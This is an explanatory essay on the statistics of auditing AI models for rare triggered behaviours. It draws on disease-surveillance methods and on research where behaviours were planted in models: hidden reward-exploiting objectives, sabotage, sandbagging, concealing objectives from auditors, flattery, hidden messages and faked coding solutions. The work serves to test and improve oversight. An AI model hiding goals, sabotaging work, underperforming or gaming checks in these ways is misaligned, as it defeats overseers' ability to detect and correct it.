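Suppose an auditor sorts 30,000 messages by subject, language and format, and 300 combinations appear exactly once. About 1% of future messages from the same population would belong to combinations missing from the sample. The auditor could use this estimate to decide whether to collect more varied inputs.

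The rule of three gives a tighter limit on the rate of harm than the Good–Turing estimate does. If all 30,000 outputs were clean, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.01%. This limit also covers the unexamined combinations, because they had a fair chance of entering the sample. The Good–Turing figure of 1% is 100 times as large. It would be the more relevant limit only if the auditor had chosen the test inputs by hand within each known combination, leaving new combinations no chance of being tested.

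An auditor can also apply the formula to kinds of misbehaviour. If a review of 100,000 outputs finds five odd behaviours that each appear once, about 1 in 20,000 future outputs should show a behaviour the review did not find. If no behaviour appears exactly once, the estimate is zero. Even then, by the rule of three, a particular unseen behaviour could occur in up to 3 in 100,000 outputs.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from absent kinds to kinds too rare to support a conclusion. Its measure is the share of future inputs that belong to kinds with fewer than τ examples in the data. With τ = 5, this share was about 95% for both motion-sensor recordings of physical activities and a set of hospital admissions. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, so most diagnoses unsurprisingly appeared fewer than five times.

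The result depends heavily on how researchers define a kind of input. Pal and colleagues got 14 kinds when they sorted one set of recordings by activity alone. When they also sorted by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 kinds, and the share of poorly covered inputs increased.

This dependence is why a small unseen mass does not rule out a trigger. An unseen mass of 1% could include a trigger with a frequency of 0.01%, since it is a hundred times larger. More importantly, the trigger may lie inside a kind that the auditor has examined thoroughly. Ten thousand political conversations could all count as one familiar kind, even though only those with an extreme supporter of one politician contain the trigger. To be sure of separating those conversations from the rest without knowing the trigger, the auditor would have to define kinds so narrowly that nearly every message was the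 only one of its kind. The estimated unseen mass would then be close to 100%.

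## Measuring the audit's own sensitivity with planted behaviours

An auditor who finds nothing cannot tell from that result whether the audit was as sensitive as calculated. If the auditor overestimated the firing rate or the grader's sensitivity, the audit is more likely to miss the behaviour than the auditor expects. In the running example, 47,600 inputs give 95% sensitivity. If the grader catches only 45% of the outputs that this trigger produces, instead of 90%, the real sensitivity is 78%. If the test environment also halves the firing rate, sensitivity falls to 53%.

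Health services check their laboratories and surveillance systems by giving them cases with known answers. Auditors can do the same with models.

### Cases with a known answer

In a typical proficiency test, an organiser sends laboratories samples containing a known amount of a chemical and tells them what to measure. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, explain why such tests overstate how well laboratories do routine work. Some laboratories reportedly stop other work, recalibrate their instruments and retrain staff for the test. They may also report the average of several analyses, although a routine sample is analysed only once. Blind tests avoid this special treatment because the samples look like routine work, but they are hard to organise and many laboratories are reluctant to take part.

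Tkachenko and colleagues tried a compromise with 14 veterinary laboratories, which knew it was a test but not what to look for. They received a description of calves dying after seizures, an image of damaged brain tissue, and liver to which the organisers had added lead. Thirteen chose to test for lead, measured it correctly and made the diagnosis. The other also chose the right test, but its subcontractor reported 0.24 micrograms of lead per gram instead of about 16, so the laboratory ruled lead out. The exercise checked the whole investigation, whereas calibrating an AI grader, like the typical proficiency test, checks one step whose task is already defined.

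Public health departments go further and send in actors posing as patients. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 such visits to emergency departments, clinics and urgent care centres, mostly in New York City. Each actor played a patient with a cough, a reported fever and an eye infection who had recently handled a dying duck in Central Park, which suggested avian influenza. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 44 visits (60%). They asked about travel in 58, but asked about contact with sick birds or other animals at the first screening in only 7.

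Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) report in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* that staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of 95 earlier New York drills, in which the actors' travel history pointed to measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome. The two sets of facilities differ, so the fall to 60% is hard to interpret, but a screening routine built around travel is a poor way to detect contact with infected birds. The 60% may also overstate usual performance, since the facilities had volunteered, their coordinators had received a handout on avian influenza, and some staff may have guessed that the patient was an actor.

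### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Epidemiologists can also estimate a surveillance system's sensitivity from real cases, using a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Ecologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* describes the medical version, in which two surveillance systems replace the two catches and a patient recorded by both counts as a recapture.

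With n₁ cases on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the lists are independent, the first list contains the same share of the second list's cases as it does of all cases. That share is m / n₂, so dividing n₁ by it gives the total number of cases.

*Hepatitis A surveillance* applies the method to cases in Catalonia from 2011 to 2015. The statutory reporting system recorded 547 cases, a network of laboratories recorded 216, and 105 cases appeared in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 1,125 cases. The published estimate is 1,121, which matches the result of a standard correction for small samples, (548 × 217 / 106) − 1. The sensitivity of statutory reporting was therefore 547 / 1,121, or 48.8%, and that of the laboratory network was 19.3%. Together, the two lists contained 658 different cases, or 58.7% of the estimated total.

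The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small, which makes surveillance look more sensitive than it is. Negative dependence has the opposite effect. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a common cause of positive dependence is that the same hospital doctors often supply both lists. The paper recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between two sources cannot be detected from those two alone.

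The Catalan study reports an odds ratio of 0.99 between its two sources as evidence that they are independent, which would give a ratio of 1. But calculating that ratio requires the number of cases both sources missed, which nobody observed. The study's estimate of 463 missed cases does give 0.99, but that estimate already assumes independence. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes the general verdict that the method's assumptions cannot "be directly tested".

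An auditor could compare the harmful outputs found by two graders in the same way. Suppose a log contains 100 harmful outputs, of which one grader finds 60 and the other 50. If their successes are independent, about 30 outputs appear on both lists and the formula gives the correct total of 100. If both graders find mostly the blatant cases, the overlap might be 45. The estimated total would then be 67, and the graders would appear to have found 97% of the harmful outputs between them when they had found only 65%. AI graders share many of their mistakes, so the method is more likely to underestimate the total than to overestimate it. It also needs some confirmed cases to compare, so it can't be used when an audit finds none.

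### Hiding a behaviour in a model

Researchers have to plant behaviours to test an audit that might find nothing. They train a behaviour into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it.

The design comes from a 2025 "auditing game" by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the automated scoring used to train it, and taught it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of human auditors identified it. Human auditors cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) used AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

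If every model in an auditing game has a hidden behaviour, auditors can score well by flagging every model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore mixed models that concealed their abilities on tests with decoys that had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two concealing models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three decoys. Their sensitivity was 50%, but that figure counts only the concealing models, so it leaves out the three false accusations.

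Anthropic later tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. The researcher who plays the equivalent role in real audits classified all five models correctly within two hours.

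Without the researcher, the agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage. It lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary. The detection formula has no term for this failure, and calibrating the grader would not have revealed it.

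### AuditBench

These games each involved a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker method that showed it good denials or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

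The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model being audited and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool | Success rate |
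|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
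| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Left to itself, the agent often did not use its tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, it never tried that tool. Some tools made the audit worse by producing false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

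How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a tool only on the first group would badly overestimate its sensitivity.

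These rates are also generous because the agent knew that every model had something to find, could make ten guesses, and was not penalised for wrong ones.

### Narrow triggers and general habits

AuditBench's behaviours differ greatly in how often they would appear in ordinary use. The next table sorts them by the condition in their descriptions.

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
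| In most conversations | Flattering the user; encouraging emotional attachment; promoting itself; growing more excitable as the conversation continues |
| In a broad range of situations | Agreeing with users who are wrong; withholding information from users who might harm animals; defending the dignity of objects |
| On a narrow subject or task | Favouring Russia in policy discussions; doubting specific AI laws; inventing citations on AI safety; building loopholes into reward functions; faking solutions to impossible coding problems |
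| With a particular user or purpose | Giving Anthropic's researchers only praise; hiding messages in text that the model believes is synthetic data |

Flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion show up in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found them by chatting. It rarely found the praise for Anthropic's researchers that way. When it made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. On the model trained to doubt AI laws, using documents and the weaker training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 with the best tools.

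Factors other than breadth also affected detection. With chat alone, the agent noticed the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Still, an overall rate of 35.5% or 58% averages over behaviours that an auditor could hardly miss and others that appear only with the right subject or user, so it is a poor guide to how well an audit would detect a behaviour with a narrow trigger.

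None of the 14 triggers is as narrow as the one in the secret-loyalty audit, where the auditors found nothing until they knew the politician's name. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly the models showed the planted behaviours in scenarios written to provoke them, which is closer to a firing rate than a trigger frequency. They did not measure how often each trigger occurs in real traffic, so nobody can place these results on a power curve.

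The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each tool's results come from 896 runs, but these are repeated attempts on 56 models and only 14 behaviours. Another thousand such runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent finds these 14 behaviours, but not of how often it would find others.

### Tracing a measured power curve

An audit team can fill this gap by planting one behaviour at several trigger frequencies. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes a precedent from disease surveillance, in which Reis and Mandl inserted 233 simulated week-long outbreaks into real records from an emergency department. They repeated this with outbreaks of different sizes and compared how often their software detected them at a fixed false-alarm rate.

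One group of researchers would train versions of a model with triggers ranging from broad to narrow, such as any mention of an election, elections in one country, and a single candidate. Because they know each trigger, they can search the sampling frame for it and measure how often it appears. A second group, knowing none of this, would then run the standard audit on the planted models and some unaltered ones.

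An easier test uses one model and varies the proportion of triggered inputs in the sampling frame. This checks the grading and reporting, but it cannot show whether a narrower trigger also fires less reliably or leaks less.

The result needs a confidence bound, as a clean audit does. If an audit's true sensitivity is s, it finds all of n independently planted behaviours with probability sⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest sensitivity that the result supports at 95% confidence:

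s = 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit finds 10 of 10 planted behaviours, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 74%. The bound is only 37% for Anthropic's 3 saboteurs out of 3, and 70% for the 13 veterinary laboratories out of 14. To support a claim of at least 95% sensitivity, an audit has to find 59 of 59 planted behaviours, or 92 of 93.

The table shows a hypothetical version of such an experiment for an audit of 10,000 inputs, with ten planted models at each frequency. The predictions use the running example's firing rate and grader, and the counts are invented to match the predictions.

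| Trigger frequency | Predicted sensitivity | Found | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 72% | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 1 of 10 | 0.5% |

Ten models per frequency give only a rough curve, but they can expose a serious mistake. If the audit found only 4 of the 10 models at the highest frequency, where the formula predicts it would find nearly all of them, one of the formula's inputs must be wrong. Because the researchers know the trigger, they could then check, for each missed model, whether the sample contained the trigger, whether the model responded to it, whether the grader flagged the response, and whether the flag reached the final report.

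The bound also assumes independent trials. Ten models trained on the same behaviour with the same recipe resemble ten prompts from one template, so they support a conclusion only about that behaviour and recipe.

Leakage, in which a planted model shows the behaviour without the trigger, can spoil the experiment. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, took care to limit it, and their planted models showed the behaviour in only 0.14% of responses to prompts without the trigger. Unaltered models scored 0.02%, probably because of grading errors, so the leakage rate was about 0.12%. If the trigger appeared in 1 in 10,000 prompts, leakage at that rate would produce about 17 times as many harmful outputs as the trigger itself. The audit would find the behaviour easily at every trigger frequency, so the curve would measure leakage instead of the audit's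 sensitivity to triggered behaviour.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A measured curve helps only if the audit finds planted behaviours about as easily as those that arise in ordinary training. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find, and there are reasons to expect either.

Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models with planted behaviours to their originals as each read the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference in internal activity often revealed the subject of the extra training. For example, a model taught false facts about baking produced words about cookery. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as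 one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces.

That remedy has proved unreliable. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when triggered. In eight comparisons using one tool for reading internal activity, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two and no different in four. Across the whole set, ease of detection varied widely even though models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. The tool identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

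Planting can also hide a behaviour by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time, one of which had begun to repeat itself in ordinary chat. A common tool for reading internal activity revealed the quirk less often in the damaged model. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A data error similarly damaged many of AuditBench's models, teaching them to add an imaginary reply from the user, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

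Taylor and colleagues give another reason why planted behaviours might be harder to find than those a model develops on its own. Their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that learned to underperform for its own ends might discuss the plan in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it, although it might also resist investigation more cleverly.

Researchers have responded by making planted behaviours more varied and lifelike. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made by many methods, including imitation, and matching and reporting the models' firing rates. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the behaviour with and without its trigger, then checking that the model's knowledge, conversation and internal activity remain close to the original's. They also blend the trained model's weights with the original's, which weakens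 the behaviour somewhat but undoes much of the damage from training. Naturally occurring cases such as calculator hacking avoid the problem, but few are well documented.

The objection is most serious for audits that read a model's internal activity or try to make it confess, because those methods can detect traces of the planting itself. Most of the evidence above concerns such methods, and Szablewski and colleagues' models were very small. A sampling audit depends first on whether the sample contains the trigger, and that probability is the same for planted and natural triggers of equal frequency. The uncertainty lies in the firing rate, the leakage and how recognisable the harmful outputs are. Researchers can vary all three when they plant a behaviour, and an audit team that does so should report the sensitivity it measured on the versions that were hardest to detect.

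## Adding up evidence over time and after release

When an audit finds no sign of a behaviour, the probability that the model is free of it depends on the audit's sensitivity and on how likely the behaviour was beforehand. That probability falls whenever the company changes the model, and rises with each day of use after release in which the behaviour isn't detected.

### From audit sensitivity to the probability of freedom

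Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, half of which have a triggered behaviour at the design prevalence, and the audit's sensitivity is 0.95. The 500 models without the behaviour all pass, provided someone checks every flag. The audit misses the behaviour in 25 of the other 500, so those pass too. Of the 525 models that pass, 500 (95.2%) are free of the behaviour.

In general, let θ be the probability that the behaviour is present before the audit, and S the audit sensitivity. After a clean result,

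Probability of freedom = (1 − θ) / (1 − θ + θ(1 − S)) = (1 − θ) / (1 − θ · S)

With θ = 0.5 and S = 0.95, the probability of freedom after a clean audit is 0.5 / 0.525, or 95.2%. With θ = 0.1 it is 0.9 / 0.905, or 99.4%. An auditor who starts 90% sure that the behaviour is present should be only 69% sure of freedom after the same clean audit. As in disease surveys, "freedom" means that the behaviour's frequency is below the design prevalence.

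The calculation is simpler in odds. A clean audit multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 1 − S, which is 0.05 here. Even odds become 1 to 20, and a second clean audit makes them 1 to 400. The second audit has this effect only if it had an independent chance of finding what the first one missed. If both audits leave out the same kind of input, the second adds no evidence about triggers in that kind of input.

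People can reasonably disagree about θ for a new model. An audit report should therefore state S, so that readers can apply the formula to their own starting probability.

### Allowing for reintroduction

An infection can enter a country the day after a clean survey. Let q be the probability that this happens between one survey and the next. Before the next survey, the probability that the infection is present is

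New θ = θ after the last survey + q − (θ after the last survey × q)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the case in which the infection was already present and is introduced again. After the first audit in the example above, θ is 4.8%. If q is 5%, θ rises to 9.5% before the second audit, and the probability of freedom falls from 95.2% to 90.5%. A second clean audit raises it to 99.5%.

Over many clean rounds, the probability of freedom approaches a ceiling. Reintroduction multiplies it by 1 − q, and a clean survey divides it by 1 − θ · S. The two effects cancel when θ · S = q, so θ settles at q / S just before each survey. After each survey,

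Highest probability of freedom = (1 − q / S) / (1 − q)

If q is as large as S, the ceiling is zero, and even an unbroken run of clean surveys cannot sustain confidence.

### Polio and the three-year rule

The campaign to eradicate polio depends on this kind of reasoning, because most people who catch the virus have no symptoms. Wild poliovirus type 1, the only wild type still circulating, paralyses about one in every 180 people it infects in poorly vaccinated populations, according to *Inferring Numbers of Wild Poliovirus Excretors Using Quantitative Environmental Surveillance* (Perepliotchikov, Ziv-Baran and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, a chain of 124 infections has an even chance of causing no paralysis.

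Vaccination can make poliovirus even harder to detect. In 2013 type 1 poliovirus spread in Israel for almost a year without paralysing anyone, because more than 90% of children had received at least three doses of the inactivated vaccine. That vaccine prevents paralysis but does little to stop infection. Health officials tracked the outbreak by testing sewage. The same strain caused 38 cases of paralysis in Syria and Iraq, where war had disrupted vaccination.

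Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated a population of 200,000 to estimate how long a country must go without a case of paralysis before officials can conclude that poliovirus has gone. After two years without a case, the chance that silent infections were continuing could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that they had stopped, and after five years the chance that they were continuing was 0.1% to 1%. The Americas had already used a three-year period for their certification in 1994, and *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* describes the simulations as additional support for that period.

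The simulations assumed that doctors would report every paralysed patient. If they reported only half, the average number of infections per reported case would double from 180 to 360. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) found that the three-year rule holds under most realistic conditions if surveillance is perfect. It also noted that surveillance probably had gaps in every documented case of prolonged silent spread. But in the model from *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation* (Koopman, Henry and colleagues, 2017), people whose immunity has faded can pass the virus on without becoming paralysed, which could extend silent spread beyond three years. Models with and without this long silent phase fitted the same records of paralysis, so those records alone were not enough to tell which was right.

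### Months of clean results in England, Wales and Australia

An epidemiologist can estimate the sensitivity of each month's surveillance and combine the estimates over time, instead of setting a fixed waiting period. O'Reilly, Grassly and colleagues (2020) did this for England and Wales in *Surveillance optimisation to detect poliovirus in the pre-eradication era*. Testing patients with paralysis or suspected meningitis had a sensitivity of 0.096 a month. Monthly sewage samples from Birmingham, Manchester, Bradford and a large London treatment works would have a sensitivity of 0.192. The paper's abstract gives 0.192 for both methods together, but its results give it for sewage alone. The combined sensitivity is 1 − (0.904 × 0.808), or 0.270.

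The table shows how many clean months it takes to reach a 95% probability of freedom, starting from even odds and ignoring reintroduction.

| Surveillance | Sensitivity per month | Clean months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 0.096 | 30 |
| Sewage only | 0.192 | 14 |
| Both | 0.270 | 10 |

O'Reilly and colleagues' own estimate, which allows for importation, starts in January 1993 and passes 95% by early 1996. For strains descended from the oral vaccine, which paralyse fewer of the people they infect, testing patients had a sensitivity of only 0.011 a month, so reaching 95% would take 22 years. Sampling more sewage works improved sensitivity much more than sampling the same ones twice as often. Similarly, an auditor usually learns more from new prompts than from repeated ones. Wales launched a wastewater programme for polio and other viruses in November 2026 (Stubbs, 2026, *New monitoring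 programme to track polio and other viruses across Wales*).

Australia's polio surveillance shows how the risk of reintroduction puts a ceiling on confidence that a country is free of disease. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated a sensitivity of 8.2% a month at a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000 people. Australia had detected one imported case in 30 years, so they set the chance of introduction at about 1 in 360 a month. From a starting value of 50%, the median probability of freedom in their simulation rose to 96.9% after five years without a detected case and 97.8% after ten, and was still 97.8% after 20. The ceiling formula, which uses average inputs, gives 96.9%, close to the simulation's average of 96.8% after 20 years.

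At a design prevalence of 1 in a million, the monthly sensitivity was only 0.9%, and the probability of freedom was 56.5% after five years and 69.3% after 20. Better surveillance would have helped more than further years without a detected case, because the formula caps the probability at about 69% however long surveillance continues. Doctors had collected adequate stool samples from only 29% of the patients they reported. Meeting the international targets for reporting and sampling would have raised the monthly sensitivity at a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000 from 8.2% to 23.8%.

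### Nigeria, where surveillance could not reach

In July 2014 Nigeria recorded what appeared to be its last case of wild polio. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, estimated from data up to March 2015 that the virus had an 84% chance of being gone and that, if it remained, a new case was at least 95% likely to appear by the end of 2015. None appeared, and the World Health Organization took Nigeria off its list of countries where polio is endemic.

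In the summer of 2016, poliovirus paralysed four children in Borno, a state in north-eastern Nigeria where insurgents held much of the territory. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) report in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* that polio workers had been unable to reach about half the state's settlements and had done no work in areas under insurgent control. Health workers found all four cases in accessible areas, but two were in children whose families had come from inaccessible ones. The closest known relative of these viruses had last been detected in 2013, so this branch had spread undetected for about three years.

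Famulare had assumed that surveillance was equally sensitive everywhere, so the location of infected people did not matter. A more cautious version of the model, in which surveillance detected only half of all cases, still gave a 93% chance of elimination by the end of 2015 if no new case appeared. But while a long enough wait will reveal the virus if surveillance misses half of the cases everywhere, waiting does not help if it misses every case in one place. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many people in the programme had believed that the inaccessible populations were too small and scattered to sustain the virus.

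*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* later reconstructed what officials could have concluded at the time. It used a scenario tree to estimate the monthly sensitivity of surveillance in each of Nigeria's 774 districts. National sensitivity was only 5% to 9% a month, partly because sewage sampling covered about 3% of the population. Starting from even odds, 23 months without a detected case gave an 85% probability that the country was free of the disease. Assuming a constant sensitivity of 7% a month gives nearly the same answer, since 0.93²³ is about 0.19 and 1 / 1.19 is about 84%.

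The estimate for Nigeria had reached 98% by August 2020, when Africa was certified free of wild polio. Officials had greatly expanded sewage sampling, and the share of settlements that polio workers could not reach had fallen from 60% in September 2015 to about 30% in December 2017, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. No wild virus has appeared in Nigeria since 2016.

The researchers regard both results as support for their method. An estimate of 85% should be wrong about one time in seven, so the virus's return does not contradict it, but two episodes are too few to show that such estimates are accurate. The result also depended on the design prevalence. The model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading, if the design prevalence had been 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Some of the model's inputs came from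 routine measures of surveillance quality, which looked excellent even as the virus circulated in places nobody could visit. Most districts reported paralysis at ten or more times the target rate.

A blind spot limits how much confidence clean results can provide. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the virus, if it survived, did so only where surveillance could not reach. With even starting odds and a sensitivity of 7% a month elsewhere, 23 clean months would give a 63% probability that the virus was gone, compared with 84% if there were no blind spot. A century of clean months would raise that probability only to 67%.

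In June 2022 the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication recommended replacing the fixed three-year period with a flexible approach, because genetic analysis and sewage sampling could give confidence sooner, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria*. The commission's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) still puts certification in 2029 at the earliest, even if the virus stops spreading by the end of 2026. The commission also plans to ask regions already certified as free of polio to show that they would have detected the virus if it had been circulating.

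### When a clean result carries over to a new version

Polio can enter a country in any month, so evidence that the country is free of it weakens over time. A model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it, and if nothing else changes either, a clean audit result keeps its value. An auditor who tests 10,000 inputs this month and 10,000 next month therefore has a sample of 20,000. Confidence should fall when something changes, and how much of the old evidence still applies depends on the kind of change.

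| What changed | What still counts | What the auditor has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every earlier output | Nothing again |
| The users | Outputs on the kinds of input still in use | Inputs from the new users |
| The system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions to the model | The old result, as a starting probability | The same messages under the new instructions |
| The tools | Outputs from settings that do not offer the new tool | Tasks that offer it, with realistic replies |
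| The model's training | The old result, as a starting probability | The new model's outputs |

New users can raise the trigger frequency above the design prevalence, even though the model itself has not changed. If a company opens its service to a new country, an earlier clean audit still applies to the old users as long as their inputs have not changed. The auditor can keep that sample and draw a separate one from the new country.

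A new system prompt could introduce or remove a trigger, because the model reads the prompt as part of every input. A difference in the software around the model can also matter, as it did for calculator hacking in OpenAI's simulation. Testing a few hundred ordinary messages before and after such a change might show that the model's usual answers are the same, but it would provide little evidence about how the model behaves under a condition that those messages do not meet.

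Retraining a model is the closest equivalent to reintroducing a disease. The old outputs came from a different model, so the auditor cannot add them to the new sample. The auditor can only use the old result to set the starting probability, after allowing for the chance q that retraining introduced the behaviour. The table gives the highest probability of freedom that a company could reach by auditing every version, for audits of 47,600 and 10,000 inputs in the running example.

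| Chance that a new version acquires the behaviour | Audit sensitivity 0.95 | Audit sensitivity 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 98.7% | 71.8% |

The smaller audit is nearly as good as the larger one if q is 1%, but if q is 20% it leaves more than a one in four chance that the behaviour is present. Skipping audits is worse than running small ones. At q = 5%, a company that is 95.2% sure one version is free of the behaviour, and then releases five more without testing them, should be only 74% sure that the last one is.

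Nobody has a good estimate of q for triggered behaviour, whereas Watkins and colleagues could at least count imported cases over 30 years. A company that has released 20 new versions without finding a new triggered behaviour can put q below about 14% with 95% confidence, but only if it would have noticed any that appeared. New problems of other kinds may not be rare, since one of the four models in OpenAI's deployment simulation study introduced calculator hacking.

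The auditor can save the work of collecting new inputs by running the old ones through the new model, but any trigger missing from the old inputs will be missed every time. If a trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 inputs, a sample of 47,600 has a 62% chance of not containing it. Running that sample on five successive versions leaves the chance at 62%, while drawing a fresh sample for each version would reduce it to 9%. Reuse is also misleading if the developer has trained the new model on those inputs, because the model may have learned to answer them well while keeping the behaviour on others.

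Retraining may leave a hidden behaviour intact. Once an audit confirms a harmful output, the company should therefore presume that later versions of the model still have the behaviour, even when a clean result would not carry over to them. The auditor can easily test this by running the input that produced the behaviour, and variations on it, on every later version.

### Checking outputs after release

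After release, users supply the realistic inputs that the auditor previously had to find or simulate in sufficient numbers. A service that receives a million messages a day and checks a random 1% of its outputs grades 10,000 a day. In the running example, one day of checking has a sensitivity of 47% and five days have 96%, as good as the full audit. The company also doesn't have to imitate the tools, date or current users, because the inputs come with the real ones.

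The disadvantage is that the behaviour occurs in real use before anyone detects it. Let c be the share of outputs that the company checks. Each time the behaviour occurs, the company detects it with probability c · Se, so the average number of occurrences up to and including the first detection is

1 / (c · Se)

With c = 1% and Se = 0.9, this is 1 / 0.009, or about 111. The trigger frequency does not appear in the formula because a rarer trigger takes longer to detect but also causes harm more slowly, and the two effects cancel. The table shows this for a million messages a day and a firing rate of 0.7.

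| Trigger frequency | Occurrences per day | Average occurrences up to first detection | Average time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 111 | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 111 | 16 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.7 | 111 | 159 days |

Surveillance for paralysis works in much the same way, with about 180 infections for each visible case. The number of events before the first detection varies widely around its average. In the monitored service, there is a 5% chance that the behaviour will occur more than 330 times before it is first detected.

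The behaviour continues after detection until the company responds, and the number of further occurrences depends on the trigger frequency. If the behaviour occurs 70 times a day and the team takes two days to review the flag and withdraw the model, it will occur another 140 times, more than it did before detection. At 0.7 occurrences a day, it will occur once or twice more. For common triggers, a faster response may therefore prevent more harm than checking more outputs.

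User reports can supplement random checks, just as sewage sampling supplements patient testing. If users independently report 1 in 200 occurrences, the average number of occurrences before one is detected falls from 111 to about 72. But users don't report harm that they welcome. For example, the extremists in Lamerton and Roger's test conversations would have had no reason to report a model that encouraged them.

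Some companies promise business customers not to read their conversations. If a trigger occurs only in those conversations, the company could check a billion other messages without finding it, just as surveillance missed the virus in Borno. The company would need the customer to run the grader, or else would have to exclude those conversations from its claim.

### Which harms can wait for detection

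A company can use the formula to work out how many outputs to check, based on the number of occurrences it would accept. To detect a behaviour after H occurrences on average, it has to check a share 1 / (H · Se) of its outputs. With Se = 0.9, it has to check 1% of outputs to detect the behaviour after an average of 111 occurrences, and 11% to detect it after an average of 10. Even if it checks every output, the average is 1.1, because the grader misses one occurrence in ten.

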